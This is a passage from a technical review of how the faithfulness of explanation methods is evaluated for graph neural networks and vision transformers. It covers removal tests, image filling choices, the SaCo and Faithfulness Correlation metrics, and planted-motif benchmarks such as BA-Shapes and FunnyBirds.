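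The choice of score and the handling of edge direction also mattered. The main results use the raw class score, or logit. When Di Mauro and colleagues used the probability instead, the effect appeared on BA-2Motifs and disappeared on SPMotif, another dataset with planted shapes. A GNN treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, so removing one still lets messages pass the other way. When the researchers ranked and removed both directions together, each ranking won under its own kind of removal in all 11 combinations.

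They repeated the comparison with GNNExplainer, whose standard implementation masks messages after the network has computed the weights. The same ranking got clearly different scores under the two kinds of removal in 7 of the 11 combinations. But when they compared message masks with structural masks, each type did better than the other under its own kind of removal in only 4 combinations. This part of the study is exploratory because repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly related rankings, and in a pilot study the rankings did not reliably settle at any number of training steps up to 1,600.

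The right kind of removal depends on the question. Structural deletion suits the question of what the network would predict if a bond did not exist, although the resulting molecule may be chemically impossible. Message suppression is better for asking how much the network uses the messages sent along the bond, but it can create internal states that never occurred in training. Methods that hold attention weights constant, such as GATT and most versions of relevance propagation, seem closer to the second question, so grading them by structural deletion may put them at a disadvantage against methods that search by deleting edges.

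The evidence for attention networks is still limited. Only three of the 11 combinations use GATv2, all on molecules, and none of the experiments involve node classification.

### What a paper needs to report

Proszewska and Siddharth compiled the evaluation criteria of 19 earlier papers on explaining GNNs. By their count, 16 papers measured sufficiency, but only 2 of these accounted for distribution shift. Necessity was measured in 7 papers, and only 1 of these accounted for distribution shift.

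The AIM framework has ten metrics. Two compare explanations with known answers. Five concern explanations of single predictions: sufficiency, necessity, stability under small changes to nodes, stability under small changes to edges, and consistency across conditions such as random seeds. The other three concern explanations of a whole model, such as typical subgraphs that it has learned to detect. AIM is designed to compare different networks, which ordinary fidelity scores do badly. If one network's logits are twice another's, the two always predict the same class, but every drop in the logit is twice as large in the first.

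AIM leaves out sparsity because Proszewska and Siddharth think it favours brevity over faithfulness. That is reasonable for a measure of quality, but readers still need to know how large the explanations are. Di Mauro and colleagues ask papers to state the kind of removal, the output, the class and the unit of removal. Together with the other problems above, this suggests that a paper should report at least:

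- whether the test keeps or removes the explanation, how large the explanation is, and how many edges the test deletes;
- whether the score uses logits, probabilities or labels, whether it refers to the predicted or the correct class, and whether it takes absolute values;
- whether the network recomputes the weights of the surviving edges, and whether the test removes both directions of an edge;
- whether the outputs come from the original network or a fine-tuned copy;
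- how random explanations of the same size score, and how much the results vary between seeds.

If the research question doesn't determine how to remove an edge, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend testing both ways. Full reporting makes a score interpretable, but a good score can still be misleading. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* reports that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect explanations that have nothing to do with how a network reaches its predictions.

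## Removal tests on images

A tester can delete an edge from a graph without replacing it, but removing part of an image means filling those pixels with other values. The choice of fill can change which explanation method ranks highest, just as the choice between structural deletion and message suppression can on graphs.

### Two removal orders and their difference

Removal tests on images use the deletion curve in both orders. For an image of $n$ patches, with $f$ as the probability of the predicted class, the areas under the two curves are:

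$$A_{\text{most}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x \text{ without the top } i), \qquad A_{\text{least}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x \text{ without the bottom } i)$$

A good heat map has a small $A_{\text{most}}$ and a large $A_{\text{least}}$. The insertion test starts from a fully erased image and restores the most important patches first. If both tests fill erased patches the same way, restoring the top 20 of 196 patches produces the same image as erasing the bottom 176. Insertion is therefore the least-important-first test run backwards and gives the same area.

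Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, recommend the difference $A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$, which Su and Luo also use. They recommend it because each area alone depends on how quickly the model fails when patches are removed at random. If a random order gives an area of 0.2, a heat map can beat random by at most 0.2 when the most important patches are removed first, but by up to 0.8 when they are removed last. With a gentler filling and a random area of 0.7, the most-important-first test has more room to separate methods. The difference avoids this problem because a random ranking scores zero on average under any filling.

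### What fills the hole

Removal tests commonly fill the removed patch with black, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the image, random noise, or content generated by a diffusion model. A ViT can instead drop the patch's token, since attention works with any number of tokens. The remaining attention weights then rise, as they do after structural deletion in a GAT.

Even for a very simple model, a removal test can rank patches differently depending on the colour that replaces them. Suppose the class score is 3 times the brightness of patch A plus 1.5 times the brightness of patch B, and the patches have brightness 0.6 and 0.9. Painting A black lowers the score by 1.8 and painting B black lowers it by 1.35, so A matters more. With a mid-grey of 0.5, the drops are 0.3 and 0.6, so B matters more. Both rankings are valid because each compares the image with a different alternative.

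Blücher and colleagues ranked standard explanation methods on 100 ImageNet images using 40 removal setups. The setups differed in how removed regions were filled, the number of regions, and how the ResNet-50 was trained. They produced 17 different rankings when the most important regions were removed first and 23 when the least important were removed first. The table shows how three of the methods ranked, from best to worst, in four setups.

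| Filling | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from a training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradient | LRP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradient |

Using the difference of the two areas reduced the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

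Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the difference much less reliable. With 10 fillings and 12 methods on a ResNet-50, its ranking of the methods still changed from one filling to the next. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues left out the fillings that remove the most information. The larger number of methods may also contribute, since more of them will have nearly equal scores and can swap places.

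Picard and colleagues also tested a ViT with 9 fillings and 6,000 explanations. The deletion ranking was as unstable as on the ResNet-50, and the insertion ranking was slightly unstable. Insertion had looked stable on the ResNet-50, but about 80% of its score there came from images far from anything in the training data. They think insertion mainly rewards heat maps that quickly bring the model back to familiar input.

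They back up these results with a proof for linear models, part of which is wrong. They correctly show that gradient times input gives the best possible deletion score when removed pixels are filled with black. Their conclusion that the plain gradient is best when noise between 0 and 1 is added is wrong. This noise raises brightness on average, so adding it to the pixels with the largest weights first raises the class score fastest, which is the worst deletion result. The general claim that the best ranking depends on the filling still holds, as the two-patch example shows.

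No method of filling in the removed part of an image is neutral. Picard and colleagues found that methods that removed more information also produced stranger images. A diffusion model keeps images realistic but can restore the evidence that the tester wanted to remove. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, the diffusion model will replace erased snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose computing, for each network, an image that makes the input to its final layer zero, and filling the holes from that image.

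For ViTs, dropping tokens looks like a sensible default. Blücher and colleagues found that it lowered the original class's probability about as much as diffusion filling did, and that the network's internal vectors were similar under both methods. But they didn't include a ViT in their ranking experiment.

A lead that holds under several fillings is better evidence than a large lead under one. Buratti and colleagues report that GradSkip beat its closest rival, MUTEX, on ImageNet with all three fillings they tried, but its lead was 2.3% with black, 4.7% with the mean colour and 12.5% with random values. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that someone could deliberately choose such settings to favour a method, and proposes ranking methods across many settings as a defence.

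### Retraining and its alternatives

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain), the idea that GInX-Eval later applied to graphs. The tester erases a growing share of the top-ranked pixels from all training and test images and retrains the network each time. ROAR has the same weaknesses as GInX-Eval, including that the shape of the erased area can reveal the class, as when the erased pixels form the silhouette of a bird.

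*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposed ROAD (Remove and Debias), an alternative that requires less computation. It fills each erased pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which blurs the outline of the erased region. With this filling, rankings with and without retraining agreed better, and so did rankings from the two removal orders. This agreement makes it easier to justify skipping retraining.

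Hesse and colleagues avoid the leak by fine-tuning the network on randomly placed holes, much as F-Fidelity does. In their single-patch test, the choice of filling hardly mattered. Rankings from mean-colour filling correlated at 0.99 with those from random filling and at 0.96 with those from blur. But the test is coarse, using only 16 large patches. It also never removes two patches together, so it would miss evidence that appears in two interchangeable patches.

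### SaCo: comparing groups of pixels

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object to erasing patches cumulatively. By the time the tester reaches the lowest-ranked pixels, the rest of the image is gone, so the curve can't show what those pixels do in the intact image. The size of the scores also has no effect on the result. Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), works as follows:

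1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually 10.
2. Add up the scores in each group to get $s_i$.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, and record the drop $d_i$ in the predicted class's probability.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also causes at least as large a drop, add the difference between their scores. Otherwise subtract it.
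5. Divide the result by the sum of all the differences.

With the groups in order of score, this gives

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

where the sign is positive for agreements and negative for violations. $F$ ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and erasing them lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10.

| Pair | Difference in score | Drops | Counts as |
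|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.30 > 0.05 | +3 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 0.30 > 0.10 | +5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.05 < 0.10 | −2 |

The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the drops were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05 instead, only groups 1 and 2 would be out of order. Their scores differ by 3 rather than 2, so the coefficient would fall to 0.4. An ordinary rank correlation would be the same in both cases.

SaCo uses the size of the scores but only the order of the drops. Drops of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 would give a perfect SaCo of 1, although the heat map assigns the first group six times as much importance as the third.

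Wu and colleagues tested ten explanation methods and a map of random scores on three ViTs and three datasets. SaCo gave the random maps a score near zero. On four common cumulative measures, random maps did about as well as several advanced methods, and sometimes beat Chefer's method. An ImageNet example suggests that these measures erase so much of the image that they hide differences between the rankings. Erasing the top 30% of the pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the ranking came from Chefer's method, raw attention or random numbers.

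Cumulative removal doesn't always fail in this way. Random order came last by a clear margin in the deletion tests of ViT Shapley, which used attention masking and a classifier adapted to missing patches. Wu and colleagues also report that Integrated Gradients did best on the three measures that erase important pixels first and worst on the one that erases them last. Taking the difference of the two areas would expose this conflict and give random maps a score of zero.

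The study supports two additions to raw attention. The table shows average SaCo scores on ImageNet.

| Attention weights from | Without gradient | With gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The gradient helps more than combining the layers, which fits Chefer and colleagues' ablation.

The number of groups affects the ranking, however. ATTCAT, a method that combines attention with gradients and token features, came sixth of the ten methods with 5 groups and second with 20. SaCo also ranks methods differently from Hesse and colleagues' test. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.16 on SaCo, but a version of it tied for first with Chefer's method on ViT-Base when Hesse and colleagues deleted one large patch at a time. This may be partly because Integrated Gradients scores individual pixels, so a SaCo group can consist of specks scattered across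 the image.

### Faithfulness Correlation in 2026

Faithfulness Correlation, another common removal measure, erases random sets of pixels $S$ and checks whether sets with higher total scores cause larger drops:

$$\text{FC} = \text{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x \setminus S)\Big)$$

In the paper that introduced HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues calculated the measure for 118 combinations of model and explanation method. The averages ran from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by 0.23. They conclude that the measure can't be distinguished from noise in any combination. They attribute this to the robustness of modern ViTs, whose predictions barely change when an important region is masked, leaving nothing to correlate.

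The conclusion that FC is useless here seems right, but the explanation is doubtful. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a second paper by largely the same team, reports the same range of FC values, with scores just as close to zero on ResNet-50, which isn't a transformer. It also reports that each run erased 224 pixels, under half a percent of a 224 × 224 image, and that each correlation used only 20 runs. With 20 runs, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies by about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, which matches the spread they observed, so the test would probably have produced noise on almost any network.

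Larger removals do affect ViTs. Hesse and colleagues divided each image into 16 patches and deleted the one whose removal did the most damage. Before any fine-tuning, this lowered accuracy from 81% to 58% for ViT-Base and from 76% to 42% for ResNet-50. The ViT was more robust, but its accuracy still fell enough for removal tests to be meaningful.

The spread for single images is also the wrong measure for judging an average. With 100 images, the sample size that the HiLRP paper gives for its full benchmark, a spread of 0.23 for single images becomes 0.023 for their average, so the largest averages may differ from zero after all. *Does Explainability Transfer?* uses a more suitable test of whether the methods rank in a consistent order across networks. For FC, it found no evidence that they do (p = 0.57).

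### Do rankings carry over between architectures?

*Does Explainability Transfer?* mainly tests whether a method that works well on one kind of network also works well on others. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet images with eight networks: ResNet-50, ViT-Base, Swin, PVT, MaxViT, MobileViT and two sizes of EfficientViT. They measured faithfulness, localisation, stability, how concentrated the maps were, and running time.

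The methods' ranking on one network only weakly matched their ranking on another. Methods were ranked on each network by how often the highest-scored pixel fell inside the box around the object. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Identical rankings would give 1 and shuffled ones about 0. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, the correlation was 0.17. Grad-CAM tied for first on ResNet-50 with a score of 0.98 but came last on the larger EfficientViT with 0.55, below the 0.61 for a random pixel.

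Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was also less stable on ViT-Base than on ResNet-50, with an average sensitivity to small input changes of 17.2 compared with 0.19. In a rerun on 100 images, a few extreme cases caused most of the high ViT-Base average. The median was 2.0, but one image reached 523.

The 0.35 comes from a localisation test, so it doesn't show whether faithfulness rankings carry over. The benchmark's second removal measure, Faithfulness Estimate, erases pixels in order of score, 448 at a time, and correlates the scores with the resulting drops in the model's output. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT. But the differences between methods on this measure were not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), which the researchers interpret as a lack of statistical power rather than evidence that the methods are equal.

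Hesse and colleagues found more agreement in their single-patch test. The ranking of methods stayed fairly stable across ResNet-50, ViT-Base and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, although most scores were lower on the ViT. They didn't test newer designs such as EfficientViT, on which Grad-CAM failed most clearly. Evidence from convolutional networks may therefore be a rough guide to faithfulness for ordinary ViTs, but it would be unwise to rely on it for models with linear attention.

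The benchmark also can't separate the effect of a network's design from that of its size, because the networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters. Its paper describes scaling the colours of all images with the standard ImageNet values, but according to the HiLRP paper, this invalidates the explanations of networks trained on a different scale. Many scores in the two papers are identical, so one of them may describe the scaling inaccurately.

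### Shapley agreement, conservation and randomised weights

The HiLRP paper relies on agreement with sampled Shapley values and on conservation instead of FC. Checking agreement with Shapley values can expose a map that gives no credit to one of two interchangeable regions. For HiLRP, the correlation was about 0.53 on both Swin and PVT, compared with 0.21 and 0.14 for the plain gradient. This result is further evidence against the robustness explanation, because Shapley values also come from masking the image. If masking had no measurable effect on these networks, no map could agree with the Shapley values this well.

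Agreement with Shapley values is therefore still a removal test, and it depends on the filling in the same way. In Blücher and colleagues' final comparison, Shapley values scored 0.47 when calculated with the same filling as the test and 0.40 with the worst of the other fillings. Sampling also adds error. The HiLRP comparison used 50 images and 64 random orders, which left an uncertainty of about 0.06 in each correlation. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) points out that sampled Shapley values are an estimate and not an upper limit on faithfulness, so a faster method can outscore them.

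Conservation requires no removal at all. It catches broken calculations, such as the AttnLRP maps that summed to zero, but not wrong shares.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced randomisation tests in 2018 to detect heat maps that don't depend on what the network has learned. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the new maps with the original. If a map hardly changes, it probably reflects the image itself, for instance by tracing its edges. In a second version, the tester trains the network on random labels. HiLRP passed the first kind of test, as did the method in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which explains a ViT's prediction by contributions from parts of the object. After the researchers randomised the vectors that represent the classes and then the fine-tuned layers, the rank correlation with the original contributions fell to zero for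 both birds and aircraft.

Raw attention and rollout don't use the final classifier, so randomising only that layer leaves their maps unchanged even though the predictions become meaningless. This is also why they give the same map for every class. The result doesn't show that they misdescribe how the network mixes the patches.

Passing is weak evidence, since a map only has to change to pass. The table shows the results of the three checks on deliberately faulty maps. The first two maps are rescaled so that their values add up to the class score.

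| Faulty map | Shapley agreement | Conservation | Randomised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same central patches for every image | Detects it if the evidence lies elsewhere | Misses it | Detects it |
| New random scores each time | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A correct map with all values tripled | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |

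## Comparing explanations with planted or annotated evidence

A removal test shows how a network reacts to a changed input, but not which explanation is correct. Other tests measure how well an explanation matches known evidence, which researchers either build into the data or have people mark by hand.

The known answer describes the data, not the network whose behavior the explanation should reflect. A match is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses the marked evidence.

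### Planted shapes and chemical groups

For graphs, the planted evidence is usually a motif, a small fixed shape added to a random graph. BA-Shapes, which the GNNExplainer paper introduced, is one large graph for classifying nodes. Its base is a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph of 300 nodes, which grows one node at a time and tends to connect each new node to nodes that already have many edges. The generator attaches 80 "houses" to the base and adds some random edges. Each house has five nodes and six edges, which form a square and a triangle that share an edge. The network has to predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside any house. For a node in a house, the correct explanation is the six edges of that house.

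Tree-Cycles does the same with six-node rings on a binary tree. In BA-2Motifs, the network instead classifies whole graphs by whether they contain a house or a five-node ring. All nodes in these datasets have the same input features, so the labels depend only on the graph structure.

In molecule datasets, the correct explanation is usually a known chemical group. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) collected several such datasets in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. From 4,337 mutagenicity molecules, they kept the 1,768 whose labels match the presence or absence of certain toxic groups, including NO₂ and NH₂. Another dataset has 12,000 molecules labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring, and the correct explanation is the atoms of that ring. Selecting molecules this way ensures that the chemical groups match the labels, but it doesn't ensure that a network uses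 those groups to make its predictions.

### Accuracy, AUC and overlap

Tortorella (2025) describes the usual procedure. The tester trains a GNN on an annotated dataset, runs the explainer and treats its output as a classification of edges. Edges in the annotated motif are positives, all others are negatives, and the explainer's scores are the predictions.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure when the motif is small. If a node's neighbourhood has 306 edges and 6 of them belong to the house motif, an explanation that marks nothing is 98% accurate. The usual alternative is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. AUC can also be high for a poor explanation. If an explainer ranks 15 wrong edges first, then the six correct ones, then the rest, its AUC is 1 − 15/300 = 0.95, although none of its top six edges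 is correct. Its average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, is only 0.18.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists synthetic data generation, evaluation metrics, and the presentation of the final explanation as three common sources of error. Presenting an explanation requires choosing how many edges to show. If the tester shows the top six because the planted house motif has six edges, the explanation relies on information that nobody would have on real data.

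Some inputs have several correct answers, so Agarwal and colleagues compute the Jaccard index with each one and keep the highest. This avoids penalizing an explainer that marks only one of two benzene rings, but it can penalize one that marks both. If only the single rings count as correct, each with six atoms, marking both scores 6/12 = 0.5, even if the network used both.

### The square and the triangle inside the house

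In BA-2Motifs, a network can distinguish a house from a ring by detecting only the house's triangle or only its square, because the ring contains neither. The table shows how a perfectly faithful explanation would score if the network relied on only part of the house, assuming the explanation assigns 1 to the edges the network uses and 0 to all others.

| Edges the network uses | Number | Jaccard index | AUC |
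|---|---|---|---|
| Whole house | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Square | 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Triangle | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Shared edge only | 1 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

An unfaithful explanation that always marked the whole house would score 1 in every row.

The last row is more plausible than it looks. Removing the edge that the square and the triangle share turns the house into a five-node ring. The two classes therefore differ by exactly one edge, and any network that classifies both correctly must respond to that edge in some way. One way is to count edges, since a graph with a house has one more edge than a graph of the same size with a ring. If the network does this, every edge matters equally, and no small explanation is faithful.

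For node classification, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* compares the house with the square and the triangle in terms of entropy, the measure of uncertainty in GNNExplainer's objective. For a rough calculation, suppose squares and triangles occurred only in houses. Knowing whether a node of BA-Shapes is in a house would leave 0.87 bits of uncertainty about its class, because it doesn't reveal the node's position within the house. Knowing whether the node is in a square would leave 0.86 bits, and knowing about both the square and the triangle would leave none. The actual values differ because the base graph also contains squares and triangles, but the house is not obviously the best explanation, even in principle.

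Ordinary GNNs probably don't detect triangles either. If all nodes start with the same features, message passing can't distinguish two separate triangles from a six-node ring, because every node has two neighbours in both. It can detect patterns in the number of neighbours. *DT+GNN* (2022) shows this with a GNN whose layers convert into readable decision trees. On Tree-Cycles, the network first found the nodes with two neighbours, then the nodes connected to them, which was enough to separate the rings from the tree. The ring node farthest from the target, three steps away, can't affect a decision that takes two layers, so an explanation that leaves it out is correct but loses points when scored against the full ring.

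### The pitfalls of Faber and colleagues

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, gave the standard account of these problems. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, and Agarwal and colleagues both build on it. There are five pitfalls:

- **Bias terms.** A network may treat one class as the default and look for evidence only of the other. The readable network in *DT+GNN* learned what a house is and classified everything else as a ring. Its explanations for houses were correct, but its explanations for rings were not, because it had used nothing in the ring.
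- **Redundant evidence.** If a graph contains more evidence than the network needs, the network may use only some of it. This can happen within a single chemical group, when one bond of NO₂ is enough to identify it. *Zorro* found the same thing on real data, where completely separate parts of the input could each account for one prediction.
- **Trivial explanations.** A rule that never consults the network may already find the answer.
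- **Weak networks.** A GNN that classifies poorly has probably not learned the planted rule, so there is no reason for its explanations to match.
- **Mismatched architecture.** Some networks can't easily compute the planted rule. For example, a GNN that averages over neighbours with identical features can't count them, so it has to solve a counting task in some other way, if at all.

On the synthetic benchmarks in *GraphFramEx* (2022), the best method was a trivial one, personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk from the target visits them. It uses the graph but not the trained network, so it can't be faithful to anything the network learned. It does well because the planted motif that determines a node's class surrounds that node.

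Faber and colleagues proposed three benchmarks to avoid these pitfalls. In one, the network predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node, so the path between the two is the evidence. Another tests whether explainers handle evidence against a class. *GraphFramEx* reports that the ranking of explainers on these benchmarks agreed with their ranking on real data, while the ranking on the older planted motifs did not. This is a good reason to prefer the newer benchmarks, though it doesn't prove that either ranking is right.

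### GraphXAI

Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid the pitfalls with a configurable generator, ShapeGGen, which is part of a library called GraphXAI. It builds a graph as follows:

1. Create about 1,200 small subgraphs. Each starts with a motif, such as a house, and grows by adding nodes that prefer well-connected neighbours.
2. Connect the subgraphs so that every node has at least one motif in its immediate neighbourhood and at most as many as there are classes.
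3. Label each node by the number of motifs there. With two classes, the network has to distinguish one motif from two.
4. Give each node 11 features, of which 4 correlate with its label in the standard version.

The generator then records which nodes, edges and features count as the correct explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers on the standard graph, which has more than 10,000 nodes. They marked the top 25% of each explanation and measured agreement by the Jaccard index. They also ran a sufficiency test, keeping only the marked part and comparing the network's new class probabilities with the original ones:

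$$\text{Unfaithfulness} = 1 - e^{-\text{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{explanation only})}$$

The table shows the results for node explanations.

| Method | Agreement (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.452 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.557 |
| Plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 |
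| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.133 | 0.541 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 |

SubgraphX is best on both agreement with the planted answer and unfaithfulness, but the two measures often give conflicting results for the other explainers. Three explainers agree with the planted answer less than random nodes do, yet all eight beat random nodes on unfaithfulness. The plain gradient is clearly better than Grad-CAM on one measure and worse on the other. Distribution shift may explain some of these conflicts, but they would also occur if the network relied on something other than the motifs.

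The design makes that quite likely. Some features correlate with the label, so a network can partly classify a node from its features without counting any motifs. Also, only motifs next to the node affect its label, but the printed formula counts every motif within the network's reach (three steps in these experiments) as part of the answer. Both points cast doubt on Agarwal and colleagues' claim that their answers are unique and avoid the known pitfalls.

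Their best-known finding is that explainers fail when the correct explanation is large. Across the eight methods, unfaithfulness averaged 0.75 on graphs with houses and was 60% lower on graphs with triangles. Part of this gap may come from the fixed 25% cut. On average, a house takes up 5 of the 11 nodes in its subgraph and a triangle only 3 of 12, so the cut leaves out more of the house even if the ranking is perfect. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the scores in the table average only 0.48 and also come from a graph with houses. Adjusting the cut to the size of the motif would show whether the explainers themselves do worse on larger motifs.

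### Segmentation masks and the Pointing Game

For images, the annotation is usually an object's outline or a box around it. The Pointing Game checks only whether the highest-scored pixel falls inside the annotation, while intersection over union, used in the FViT experiments, compares the whole highlighted region with it. Both measure localisation, or how well the map shows where the object is.

These scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score poorly. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that such comparisons mainly evaluate the model rather than the explanation method.

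The scores can be poor measures even of localisation. In the HiLRP study, Nishankar and colleagues used a fixed central blob as a control. It beat every real method on average precision and intersection over union, and came close to the maximum score in the Pointing Game. A high score on images of large, central objects therefore doesn't show that a map depends on the image, let alone on the network.

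Nishankar and colleagues prefer to measure the share of total relevance that falls on the object, minus the share of the image that the object covers. If the object covers 40% of the image and receives 70% of the relevance, the score is 0.3, while a uniform map scores 0. They report that only this measure separated the methods, although they calculated it with boxes rather than exact outlines. Subtracting the area corrects for the object's size but not its position. A narrow central blob would still score well on central objects, so the control remains necessary.

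Testing on images with off-centre or multiple objects would solve the problem more directly. In the grid test for B-cos networks, for example, a central blob covers the four images equally and scores 25%, the same as rollout.

### FunnyBirds: removing a beak from a rendered scene

FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023, comes closer to testing faithfulness on images. It consists of computer-rendered cartoon birds, and each class has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because the scenes are synthetic, a tester can render the same bird without its beak and show the background behind it, which leaves no hole to fill. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so such birds are not new to the network.

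One of the tests removes each part in turn and records how far the class score drops. It also adds up the explanation's scores within each part and checks whether the two measures rank the parts in the same order. Suppose removing the tail lowers the class score by 4, removing the beak lowers it by 1, and removing the feet changes nothing. A faithful map should rank the tail first, then the beak, then the feet. A map that covers the whole bird evenly would get a good localisation score but do badly on this test, because it would rank the parts by size.

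This test compares explanations with how the network itself reacts when a part is removed, rather than with human judgements of which parts matter. Because it removes one part at a time, it misses evidence when two parts can replace each other. Other tests in the framework address this by using the class definitions to work out which combinations of parts are enough to identify a bird.

FunnyBirds provides little evidence about ViTs. The original study included a standard ViT-Base, but most of its networks were convolutional, and Nishankar and colleagues describe the benchmark as serving primarily convolutional models. FunnyBirds provides no evidence about Swin, PVT or linear attention, where explanation methods differ most. Such tests are possible, since any classifier can be trained on the images, but good results would apply only to networks that recognise cartoon birds by five parts,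 a much simpler task than ImageNet.

### When a known answer tests faithfulness

An explanation's agreement with a known answer is evidence of faithfulness if the network solves the task reliably, can solve it only by using the planted evidence, needs all of that evidence, and does not predict the class by default. If the network could have used several parts of the input, the tester has to find out which ones it used.

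The most direct check is to edit the evidence. Swapping the house for a ring in the same base graph should change the prediction, and moving the house to a different base graph should not. Swapping is safer than deleting, because the result is still the kind of graph the network was trained on. Smaller edits can then show which part of the house matters:

| Edit | Network needs the whole house | Network uses the triangle | Network uses the square |
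|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the edge opposite the triangle | Changes | Stays | Changes |
| Remove one of the two roof edges | Changes | Changes | Stays |
| Remove the shared edge | Changes | Changes | Changes |

If the prediction stays the same after the first edit, the tester should not treat the whole house as the correct explanation. The first two edits produce unfamiliar shapes, so their results are less certain than those of a swap.

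*BAGEL* includes a similar check in its benchmark. It chooses nodes that a network misclassifies and connects each of them to training nodes with the same correct label. After retraining the network, it keeps only the nodes that are now classified correctly and tests whether explanations include the added edges, called decoys. If a node has 10 decoys and an explanation of 20 edges contains 6 of them, precision is 0.3 and recall is 0.6. The changed prediction is evidence that the network uses the decoys, which planted motifs alone don't provide. But retraining alone can also change a prediction, and even a network that uses the decoys may need only a few of them. Removing the decoys from the retrained network's input would show whether its prediction depends on them.

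A deliberately biased network tests the opposite case, in which the network can classify graphs without using the planted motif. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao et al. (2023) created 3,000 graphs and controlled how often each motif appeared with a particular type of base graph. When the two were linked, a network could learn to classify the graph by its base. PGExplainer nevertheless gave nearly the same explanations as for an unbiased network, still highlighting the motif. Comparing these explanations with the planted motif would have given PGExplainer a good score even though they didn't reveal the bias. Zhao et al. acknowledge that they don't know the correct explanation for the biased network, which may have used the motif as well. Testing that network on graphs that pair motifs with the "wrong" base would show how much it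 relied on each.

Swapping the motif could also help explain why random edges beat the planted ones in Amara and colleagues' sufficiency test on BA-2Motifs. If the network ignores the planted edges, the swap will not change its output, so a change would mean that the problem more likely lies in the sufficiency test.

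## Graph networks that select their own explanation

A tester who compares an explanation with planted evidence first has to find out whether the network uses that evidence. Self-explaining GNNs should make this step unnecessary, because they predict from their own explanation. If $e$ is the extractor that selects the subgraph and $c$ the classifier that receives it, the prediction is

$$f(G) = c(e(G))$$

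### How the network selects a subgraph

Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, describe the usual steps:

1. A GNN runs on the full graph and computes a vector for every node.
2. A small network takes the vectors at the two ends of each edge and returns a score between 0 and 1. (Some models score nodes instead.)
3. The GNN runs again, this time multiplying the messages along each edge by the edge's score.
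4. The classifier pools the new node vectors and predicts the label.

PGExplainer also predicts a mask from node vectors, but it does so for a finished GNN. Here the extractor and the classifier learn together.

The extractor processes the whole graph, even though the classifier receives only the selection. In most models the selection is also soft, so an edge with a score of 0.3 still passes on 30% of its message, although a printed explanation may show only the highest-scored edges.

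If training rewarded only correct predictions, the extractor could keep the whole graph. According to *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022), the early Graph Information Bottleneck therefore combined a prediction term with a compression term. Later designs limit the selection in different ways.

### GSAT, DIR and SMGNN

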